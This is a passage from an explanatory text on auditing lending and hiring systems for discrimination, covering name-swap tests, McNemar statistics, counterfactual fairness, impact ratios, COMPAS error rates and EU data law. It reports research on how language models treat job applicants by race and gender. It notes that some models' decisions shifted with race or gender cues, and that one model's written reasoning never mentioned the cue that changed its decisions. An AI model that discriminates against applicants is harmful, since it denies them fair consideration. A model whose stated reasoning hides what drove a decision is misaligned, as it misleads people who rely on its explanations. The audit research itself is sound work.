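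Without the random seeds, chance variation can hide whether an owner restricted the search for explanations. In 25 of 100 paired runs, a search that was forbidden to change sensitive inputs changed fewer inputs on average than an unrestricted one, even though the restriction should make explanations longer by ruling out some short ones. This can happen because the method stops at the first explanation that works. An auditor with only the explanations can detect almost nothing. One exception is when the explanations, taken together, are too complicated for the model the owner claims to use. For example, if they show that a higher income helps women and hurts men, they cannot all come from a model that only adds up points for income and gender.

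Hinns and colleagues recommend that owners declare their seeds in advance and that regulators set standard procedures for each sector. An auditor with query access can avoid the problem by submitting two applications, one from a woman and one from a man, each with an income of €28,000, and comparing the decisions.

### Paired tests, from housing to software

Fair-housing groups in the United States used this method before the models existed. They sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, with matching finances to the same landlord and compared what the landlord offered them. Economists adapted the method to hiring by sending employers fictitious applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with distinctively white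 names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

Two human testers always differ in small ways, and an employer may notice two identical CVs. An auditor who queries a model can submit exactly the same application twice. For Ms A, she needs only one new query:

Original: 40 + 30 + 0 = 70, refused

Favoured postcode: 40 + 30 + 20 = 90, approved

Changing the postcode would have reversed this refusal, but it would not have reversed the refusal of a neighbour without steady income, whose score would rise only to 60. The result of a swap therefore applies only to the person tested, and the auditor has to repeat the swap on other files before she can say how many refusals depended on postcode.

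Suppose the lender's file also records Ms A's ethnicity, although the formula does not include it. The auditor changes that entry and resubmits the application. The score is still 70, and the same change would leave any other applicant's score unaltered. This proves that the formula does not directly use the recorded entry, but it does not show that ethnicity has no bearing on who gets a loan.

### Designing the test

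Real systems need more preparation than the invented lender:

1. **Choose the fact to vary.** It should come from the dispute or from the law, not only from the owner's explanation, and the auditor should fix it before she sees any results.
2. **Decide what must change with it.** A new postcode needs a matching street address. A change of gender may require a new first name, title and pronouns. Each added cue makes the application more coherent but makes it harder to say which cue the model responded to.
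3. **Build realistic pairs.** The auditor should start from real applications where she can, and discard impossible combinations, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience. She also needs many names for each group, so that one odd name cannot drive the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives the men and women in each racial group the same surnames.
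4. **Repeat the queries if the output varies.** If a model approves the same application in 60% of runs, two identical submissions will get different decisions 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. One changed decision then proves nothing, and the auditor has to compare approval rates over many runs. To tell a rate of 60% from one of 80%, she needs roughly 80 runs of each version by the usual statistical standards. Setting a language model's randomness control to zero helps but does not guarantee identical outputs, as Vohra and Ravikiran point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026).
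5. **Count the pairs with different decisions.** These are the discordant pairs, and they carry all the information about which version the model favours.

The test also needs a control that should produce a difference, so that an auditor who finds no effect of names can show that her method would have detected one. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) varied job qualifications as well as names, and had 15 experts review the job descriptions and check which résumé in a pair should rank higher.

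### Counting the discordant pairs

Gao and colleagues ran the hiring experiment on 14 language models. They used 6,006 real US job advertisements and built four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

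McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the pairs in which both applicants got the same answer. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named applicant did. If the names make no systematic difference, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. The gap in interview rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Five of the 14 models show how much the counts can vary:

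| Model | Release | Yes to white name only (b) | Yes to Black name only (c) | Gap in points | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |

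GPT-oss-120b has no significant gap, but its decision differed between the two names in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total. The lack of a significant gap might satisfy a regulator interested in group discrimination but not a rejected applicant, since another name could have got her an interview. Random variation could also have caused many of these flips, and it would add to b and c about equally. Only repeated runs of unchanged applications can separate the effect of the name from random variation, so the auditor needs them most when the dispute is about one person.

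McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs that share a job advertisement are not. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated the uncertainty with pairs grouped by advertisement and reached the same conclusions. The problem is worse for an auditor who builds 50 pairs from one person's file, because all 50 test how the model treats that file.

### Name-swap audits of hiring models disagree

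In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, while all 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues think that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage may explain the reversal. That is plausible, but their sample includes only one older model.

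Their prompt was short and said little about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how much such details matter. They gave models IT résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black and female candidates.

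The details interacted unpredictably. With information about Meta in the prompt, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference. An employer that tests its supplier's model with a generic prompt could easily miss a gap in its own system.

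Karvonen and Marks also read the models' reasoning. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the demographic signal. Neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning for any of these decisions.

An audit's findings also depend on which output it tests. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini's average estimate as an ordinary recruiter was $899 higher for men. The same model favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' interview decisions, so an auditor who looked only at interviews would have missed the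 pay gap.

The two studies also used different cues, and Keita and colleagues' versions differed in more than names. The men's résumés contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic". The researchers therefore ran a further test on 300 résumés, using identical descriptions for the male and female versions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions for the rest. The headline figures therefore measure the combined effect of all these cues. Real résumés may combine them in a similar way, but an employer accused of penalising women's names could fairly object that the figures reflect more than names.

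Some of the newest audits found little evidence of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés and also found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

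Vohra and Ravikiran's result deserves weight because they tested what their method could detect. When they planted an artificial disparity of 0.50 in the rankings, the analysis recovered 0.48. When they planted one of 0.10, it recovered 0.08, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The audit can therefore rule out large effects more confidently than small ones. The audit also used short prompts, and Karvonen and Marks got reassuring results from similar prompts until they added realistic detail.

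A plain side-by-side test can also produce only ties, which leave the auditor with nothing to measure. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. Asked later what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence that they were hiding a preference. When the names were mixed among applications of varying quality, the models called the request a fairness or bias test only 2% of the time. Being first on the list helped candidates by an amount at least comparable to the largest demographic effect on the rankings. Roy and colleagues found that order also mattered when models compared two résumés, so an auditor of any ranking tool should rotate the candidates' positions.

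Results in these studies changed with the model, the prompt and the output, so they do not support a general presumption that hiring models penalise minority names, or that they treat names equally. Neither an employer nor an applicant can settle a complaint by citing a published audit of the same base model. The auditor has to test the system as the employer configured it, including steps that come before the decision. A recruiter may read only a summary of each résumé, for example, and *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that summaries written by language models varied with the race suggested by the applicant's details much more often than with gender.

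### What a swapped name stands for

A name-swap test directly measures only the response to a name. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases that Vohra and Ravikiran drew on, describes names as a coarse proxy for race, because some names signal race more strongly than others and names also signal social class. A gap in results between two names may partly reflect what the names suggest about the income of the applicants' parents.

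The opposite error is also possible, since a model may show no gap because it did not pick up the signal of group membership. Keita and colleagues checked this by asking four models to identify the group behind a sample of their versions, which also listed affiliations and sometimes a language. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time. They did so only 48% of the time for the Native American versions and 8% for the white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Without such a check, a finding of no gap for Native American applicants would be hard to interpret.

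Deleting the name does not remove the signal either. Karvonen and Marks took names off résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Colleges also differ in prestige, so the swap alone could not prove that race was the reason. The researchers got stronger evidence by neutralising a pattern inside the models that they had associated with race using separate data, which sharply reduced the gap. An auditor with only query access could not have run that check. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which nine models with public parameters could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés without names.

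### When the model never receives the protected fact

The invented lender is a harder case because changing Ms A's recorded ethnicity does not change the decision, but her postcode may carry much the same information. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, point out that methods based only on inputs and outputs can reveal only how a model's outputs relate to the facts it takes as inputs. In their simulated labour market, age and gender influence how much experience people have, and one of the hiring models uses experience alone. Changing gender cannot reveal a gender effect in that model, because gender is not one of its inputs.

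In their simulation, only 23% of one gender group apply for jobs, compared with 63% of the other. No test of applicants can reveal this additional problem.

Counterfactual fairness deals with indirect effects by asking what else would have been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a model fair to a person with characteristics x and group a if, for every possible output y and every other group a′,

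P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the model's output, A is the group and U stands for background factors that nobody observes directly. The arrow means setting the group to a given value and letting everything that depends on it change too. A counterfactual test that changes only the recorded ethnicity holds the postcode fixed, whereas this definition lets the postcode change if ethnicity affects where people live.

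The calculation needs a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each fact about a person comes about. Suppose that Ms A belongs to a minority that makes up half of all applicants, and that segregated housing has left 30% of the minority and 70% of the majority in the favoured area. Suppose also that each person has a housing position u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which sums up savings, family help and luck. Members of the majority live in the favoured area if u is above 0.3, members of the minority only if it is above 0.7. Income does not depend on the group. Kusner and colleagues' method then has three steps:

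1. Infer the background factors from what is known. Ms A lives outside the favoured area, so her u lies between 0 and 0.7.
2. Change her group to the majority.
3. Work out what follows. She would now live in the favoured area if her u is above 0.3, which has a probability of (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 57%.

Ms A, a member of the minority, scored 70 and had no chance of getting the loan. Had she been a member of the majority, she would have had a 57% chance of scoring 90 and getting it. The formula is therefore not counterfactually fair to her, even though her ethnicity is not one of its inputs.

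The weakness is that the answer depends on the equations assumed. If instead where someone would live as a member of one group tells us nothing about where they would live as a member of the other, Ms A's probability is 70%. Both causal models predict the same share of each group in each area, so no amount of housing data can show which is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the equations is a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

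Some also dispute whether the question makes sense. Hansen and Loftus note that scholars disagree about treating social categories as causes. If belonging to a minority partly means having grown up in certain neighbourhoods and attended certain schools, there may be no version of Ms A who differs only in her ethnicity.

The alternative, a test that changes only the recorded fact, also makes assumptions, and they can make its results badly wrong. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A model that uses only the car's colour overcharges them, yet it passes any test that changes race alone, because race is not an input. In a linear version of the example, a model that uses both race and colour can correct for the difference in colour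 preference, and its prices are counterfactually fair. That model would fail the test, because changing race while keeping the car red changes the price.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models because they make such assumptions explicit, so people can argue about them. For an auditor, that is probably their best use. She could not defend the 57% figure under hostile cross-examination, but the diagram behind it shows which facts might depend on ethnicity and so which inputs to swap. In Ms A's case, the auditor can then use the query to establish that postcode decided the refusal, and housing records to establish how closely postcode tracks ethnicity, without any causal model. Whether the lender may still use postcodes, for example because they predict repayment, is a legal question. A comparison of approval rates would show how many people the rule affects.

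### Testing today's model for last year's decision

A test describes only the current system. Gao and colleagues measured a clear racial gap in GPT-3.5-turbo, but someone rejected by that model who tested GPT-5.4-mini instead would find no significant gap. Owners also change prompts, thresholds and data sources without changing the model.

The auditor should therefore begin by submitting the original application unchanged. If today's system gives Ms A 85 points, or approves her at 70, it is not the system that refused her. If it gives her 70 and refuses her again, that is evidence that the system is the same, but not proof. Suppose the lender has since cut the postcode bonus from 20 points to 4. Ms A still scores 70, because she never received the bonus, but changing her postcode now raises her score only to 74, and she is still refused. An auditor who trusted the matching score would wrongly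 conclude that postcode had not decided last year's case. Resubmitting a few dozen old applications from both areas would expose the change, because approved applicants who once scored 90 would now score 74.

This check is weaker for language models because the same version can answer differently from one run to the next. A set of old cases with known outcomes can still show that today's system behaves differently, but it cannot prove that nothing has changed. If the owner cannot supply the version that made the decision, along with its prompt and settings, testing the current system mainly helps people who apply now. That test may be enough for a regulator to order a change, but Ms A, who wants last year's refusal overturned, would still have to show that the lender used the same rule then.

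## Comparing past outcomes across groups

A counterfactual test needs a working copy of the system. An auditor without one can still compare how often members of each group got what they applied for, using only the system's past decisions and some record of who belongs to which group. The comparison can expose the effect of a rule like the postcode bonus, but it is much weaker evidence of why the groups fared differently.

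### Fixing the terms before looking

An auditor who picks her method after seeing the results can find or lose a disparity almost at will, just as an owner can pick a convenient explanation. She should therefore put five choices in writing first:

1. Define the population, meaning the product, the months and the version of the model. She also has to decide how to treat people who withdrew or applied twice.
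2. Define the favourable outcome. The model's recommendation and the final decision can differ, and a loan at a punishing interest rate may not count as a success.
3. Say where the information about group membership comes from.
4. Choose the measure.
5. Set the size of disparity that matters, and decide who has to prove that the system is above or below it.

### The approval gap and the impact ratio

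Suppose that housing is less segregated than in the last example, so that 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, Ms A's group, live in the favoured area. Half of each group has steady income, wherever they live. The lender approves only people with both advantages, so it approves 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of group 1 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of group 2. Two measures summarise the difference:

Approval gap = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

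Impact ratio = 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

The gap exists even though changing the recorded ethnicity on any application would alter no decision.

The gap and the ratio can rank lenders differently. Approval rates of 3% and 2% give a gap of 0.01 and a ratio of 0.67, while rates of 90% and 75% give a gap of 0.15 and a ratio of 0.83. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The invented lender approves 30% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, a ratio of 0.67. Counting refusals instead gives rates of 70% and 80% and a ratio of 0.88, which makes the disparity look much smaller.

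US agencies have long used the impact ratio in employment cases. Under the four-fifths rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged some groups from applying. Larger differences may not count if they are based on small numbers. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had said beforehand that the rescission would not affect how other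 agencies apply the guidelines.

The rule has always been a crude test. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculated that it would miss many real cases of discrimination and flag many employers that had not discriminated. If two groups of 40 applicants each have the same 25% chance of approval, the observed ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance more than half the time.

The warning about discouraged applicants applies to any measure. Suppose each group has 200 applicants, and the lender approves 60 from group 1 (30%) and 40 from group 2 (20%). Word then spreads that the lender refuses everyone outside the favoured area, and half of the 120 people in group 2 who live outside it stop applying. The lender still approves 40 people from group 2, but because only 140 now apply, the approval rate rises to 29%. The gap almost disappears even though nobody has gained a loan.

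### An audit as a hypothesis test

With 200 decisions in each group, chance could account for part of the gap. The usual calculation is

Standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.043

95% interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.043, or about 0.02 to 0.18

If those 400 decisions are all the lender ever made, the gap of 0.10 is a fact about the past. The interval matters when the auditor wants to infer how the system treats applicants in general. It excludes zero but is consistent with both a trivial gap and a very large one.

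Whether the lender passes depends on a choice that is partly legal. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the statistical procedure that keeps to a starting assumption until the evidence against it is strong enough. They write the requirement as a quantity g, which must be zero or less for the system to comply. For the approval gap,

g = |approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 2| − η

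where η is the largest gap that the rule tolerates. The starting assumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, then works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof.

Suppose the regulator tolerates a gap of 0.05. If it presumes that the lender complies, the auditor has to show that the true gap is larger than that. The observed gap of 0.10 exceeds the tolerance by 0.05, or about 1.2 standard errors (0.05 / 0.043). The conventional test requires more than 1.64, so the lender passes. If the regulator presumes that the lender does not comply, the lender has to show that the true gap is smaller than 0.05. It cannot do that when the observed gap is 0.10, so it fails on the same 400 decisions.

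The presumption also affects how much evidence the owner will want to release. A lender that is presumed compliant gains by releasing little. With the same approval rates as before and 40 decisions in each group, the interval would run from −0.09 to 0.29 and prove nothing. Under the opposite presumption, the lender needs data to clear itself. Even if it had approved exactly 25% of each group, it would need roughly 400 decisions per group to show that the gap was below 0.05. That seems a fair demand on a large bank, but a small lender could fail to meet it because it has too few customers. Cen and Alur say that the choice of presumption should reflect who is meant to bear the burden under the law, and they do not claim that either presumption is always right.

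They use the framework to criticise New York's hiring rules, which call for statistically significant results without naming the null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. A statistically significant result can lead an auditor to reject that assumption, but never to confirm it. If the auditor assumes that the employer complies, and the employer does, no amount of data will produce the result that the rules seem to demand.

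The auditor also has to choose an acceptable error rate, usually a 5% chance of flagging a compliant system. A lender that fails the test is not necessarily 95% likely to have broken the rule. If 100 lenders in 1,000 break the rule and the test catches half of them, it flags those 50 and also 45 of the 900 compliant lenders, so only 50 of the 95 flagged lenders broke the rule. Cen and Alur add that repeated testing undermines the 5% limit. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that the system treats identically has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

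Courts have sometimes required more evidence than any formula does. Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a case in which a judge found the claimant's sample too small and noted that the claimant had offered no expert to interpret the results. The law firm adds that a significant result is often only the start of the inquiry.

### What to hold equal

A gap can arise because the groups differ in something that the lender may properly consider. If fewer people in group 2 had steady income, even a lender that looked only at income would approve fewer of them. Auditors therefore often compare people who are alike in other respects, as the New York examiners did with their regression on Apple Card applicants. The result then depends on which respects the auditor chooses:

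| Applicants compared | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Those with steady income | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Those in the favoured area | 60 of 120 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Those outside the favoured area | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 of 120 (0%) |

Comparing applicants with equal incomes doubles the gap to 20 points. The gap disappears among applicants with the same postcode, because postcode is the input that produces it. An owner can truthfully report that it treats similar applicants alike if its definition of "similar" includes the disputed input. An auditor should accept adjustments only for inputs with their own justification, and should publish the unadjusted gap beside the adjusted one.

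A disparity is therefore a reason to ask for a justification, but not yet proof of discrimination. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question for hiring tools is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, was defending the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act, which can make a practice unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate.

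Comparing outcomes across groups now supports fewer legal claims against American lenders. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the federal consumer finance regulator removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending rule, effective July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the doctrine survives in the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and in some state laws. The same approval gap could therefore support a claim against a mortgage lender but be of little use against a credit card company under the federal rule.

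### COMPAS and the two kinds of error

Where the later outcome is known, an auditor can compare how often the decisions were wrong for each group, which approval rates don't show. The best-known example involves COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10.

The newsroom ProPublica audited it without any access to the model. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched pretrial defendants to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and took each person's race from the sheriff's files. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above 4 as higher risk. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white:

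| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had rated higher risk. For Black defendants it was 805 / (990 + 805), or 45%, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had rated lower risk. This rate was higher for white defendants, so they benefited more from this kind of mistake. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

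In reply, Northpointe cited the last row of the table, positive predictive value, which is the share of people rated higher risk who were later arrested again. This share was similar for both races, so a judge could interpret a high score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race. Other critics showed that COMPAS was also well calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

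Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the measures are tied together by

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. In these data p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool achieved a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups. Its false positive rate would be about 45% at the higher base rate and 28% at the lower one. Unless the base rates are equal, a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates of at least one kind.

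*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that express a probability. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in every group, and so do people who do not reoffend. All three can hold together only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly. They can nearly hold only if one of those two situations nearly holds. The proof applies to human judges as well as software.

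The theorems explain the pattern, but they do not show whether it was acceptable. Chouldechova considers a sentencing policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer term. If that rating added 12 months, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average (0.45 − 0.23) × 12, or about 2.6 months more than white defendants. A court may care about that difference even if the scores are equally predictive for both races. An auditor who plans to compare errors should therefore decide beforehand which mistake does the most harm to the people concerned, and explain why.

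The data had faults too. ProPublica checked 400 of its matches and found 3.75% were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a processing mistake that had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changed the predictive values but had little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's central finding still held. Critics also thought a cut-off of 4 was too low, but the error rates remained unequal at a cut-off of 7.

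Arrest records pose a harder problem. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, note that these records reflect surveillance, detection and recording as well as offences. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that distorts the base rates and all the figures the two sides cited against each other.

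### Outcomes that nobody observes

ProPublica could follow defendants of every risk level after their release, but a lender finds out only whether the people it approved repaid. Suppose 54 of the 60 approved applicants in group 1 repaid, and 36 of the 40 in group 2. The repayment rate is 90% in both groups, which the lender may present as evidence of equal treatment.

We cannot tell from the lender's records how many reliable payers it turned away. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the lender wrongly refused no one in either group. If all of them would have repaid, it wrongly refused 140 of the 194 reliable payers in group 1 (72%) and 160 of the 196 in group 2 (82%). The records are consistent with any rate between these extremes, so without further assumptions we cannot tell even which group had the higher rate.

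The invented lender has an even more basic problem. It has never approved anyone from outside the favoured area, so its records contain no evidence that such people repay less often. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where an employer sees how the people it hired perform and may wrongly apply the findings to those it always excluded. A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants below the threshold, or by finding out how refused applicants fared with other lenders. However, random approvals cost money, and people who found credit elsewhere may differ from those who did not.

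When the evidence allows only a range of answers, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the decision would be justified across the whole range. Auditors could sensibly use this test too, because it lets them reach a conclusion without claiming to know the missing outcomes.

### Whether the decision was justified

Suppose the lender finds outside evidence. Another lender, which operates in both areas, reports that borrowers from the favoured area repay 10 percentage points more often. Postcode then predicts repayment, but it may do so only because it stands in for something else, such as savings. Mukundan and colleagues use a standard formula for the effect of leaving out such a factor:

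b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

Here b₁ is the apparent effect of postcode, β₁ is its effect after accounting for savings, and β₂ is the effect of savings. When postcode is a yes-or-no variable, the final fraction is the difference between the shares of people with savings in the two areas. If savings raise repayment by 20 points, and 70% of borrowers in the favoured area have savings against 30% elsewhere, the difference in savings explains 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8 of the 10 points, and postcode itself adds only 2. The lender could ask about savings directly and drop most of the postcode bonus with little loss of accuracy.

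No test of the lender's model would reveal this, because the missing fact was never in the model. Mukundan and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is not enough to justify a decision. They also ask about validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the particular claim the institution relies on. Their hiring example is a model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. An employer who reads a low score as a sign of poor diligence is making a new, untested claim, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. Rejecting the applicant then needs its own justification.

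The paper separates construct validity, which is whether an output measures what its name suggests, from internal validity, which is whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship. External validity is whether the finding applies to the people and setting at hand. The invented lender would have to show this before relying on findings about another lender's borrowers. The paper's positive example is software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. High accuracy is meaningful there because doctors can see the condition in the image and agree on what it is.

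Mukundan and colleagues want the institution to write a "Validity Case" that states the claim, the evidence, the permitted uses and what happens if the evidence fails. For Ms A's lender, the claim might be that a favoured postcode indicates a better chance of repayment among people with the same income and savings. An auditor could test that claim against data, but could do little with a general assurance that the model is accurate.

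### When nobody recorded the group

All these comparisons require knowing which group each person belongs to. Owners often have no record of this, either because they never asked or because they feared that holding the information would look suspicious.

In the United States, the supply of data on workers' race and sex is shrinking. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workforce. In December, it voted to end them, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The reports covered employees but not rejected applicants, so they were never enough for a full audit of hiring. But an employer that no longer has to report these figures has less reason to collect them.

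Where the rules allow it, an auditor can instead estimate group membership from names or addresses. Errors in these estimates usually make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the method classifies 80% of each correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the decisions. The lender's true approval rates of 30% and 20% would then appear as 28% and 22%, reducing the gap from 10 percentage points to 6.

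An auditor can also overestimate the gap. Suppose she guesses each person's group from postcode alone, assigning everyone in the favoured area to group 1. She would be right 60% of the time. But the lender approves half of the people in that area and nobody outside it, so she would report a gap of 0.50, five times the real one. An auditor should avoid estimating the group from an input that the model may use, and should check her method on people whose group she knows. Asking applicants for their group is better, though those who answer may not be typical.

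### Sensitive data under EU law

European auditors also face a legal obstacle, because EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so auditors can more easily compare outcomes for men and women. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) discusses the resulting clash between data protection and non-discrimination law, and an exception that the EU's AI Act made for organisations that develop high-risk systems. The exception did not cover organisations that only used such systems.

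In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems. The reason given in the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, or from tools outside the high-risk category, such as some that score applications for public permits.

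The owner may process the data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It has to limit access, record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article permits the newly covered organisations to use the data but does not require them to test for bias. The campaign group EDRi nevertheless argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the new law weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The National Law Review reported in January that the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the requirement of strict necessity. The final text keeps it.

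One condition in Article 4a limits outside audits: the owner may not send the sensitive data to other parties or give them access to it. The article does not specify whether an auditor hired by the owner counts as another party, but an independent auditor who wants the raw file very probably does. She may have to write the analysis, have the owner run it on the protected records, and receive only the totals for each group. The owner would then supply both the decisions and the group labels, and she would need another way to check that neither had been altered.

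## Confirming that the records and the model are the real ones

An auditor who recalculates an attribution, swaps a postcode or measures an approval gap assumes that the model being tested is the one that refused Ms A, and that the records are the ones the lender's decisions produced. If either assumption is wrong, the auditor can carry out these tests correctly and still learn nothing about her refusal.

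If the lender handed over a copy of its formula without the postcode bonus, Ms A would still score 70, but her postcode would get an attribution of zero and changing it would not affect her score. As with the reduced bonus described earlier, re-running other past cases would expose the difference, if someone had kept the right records.

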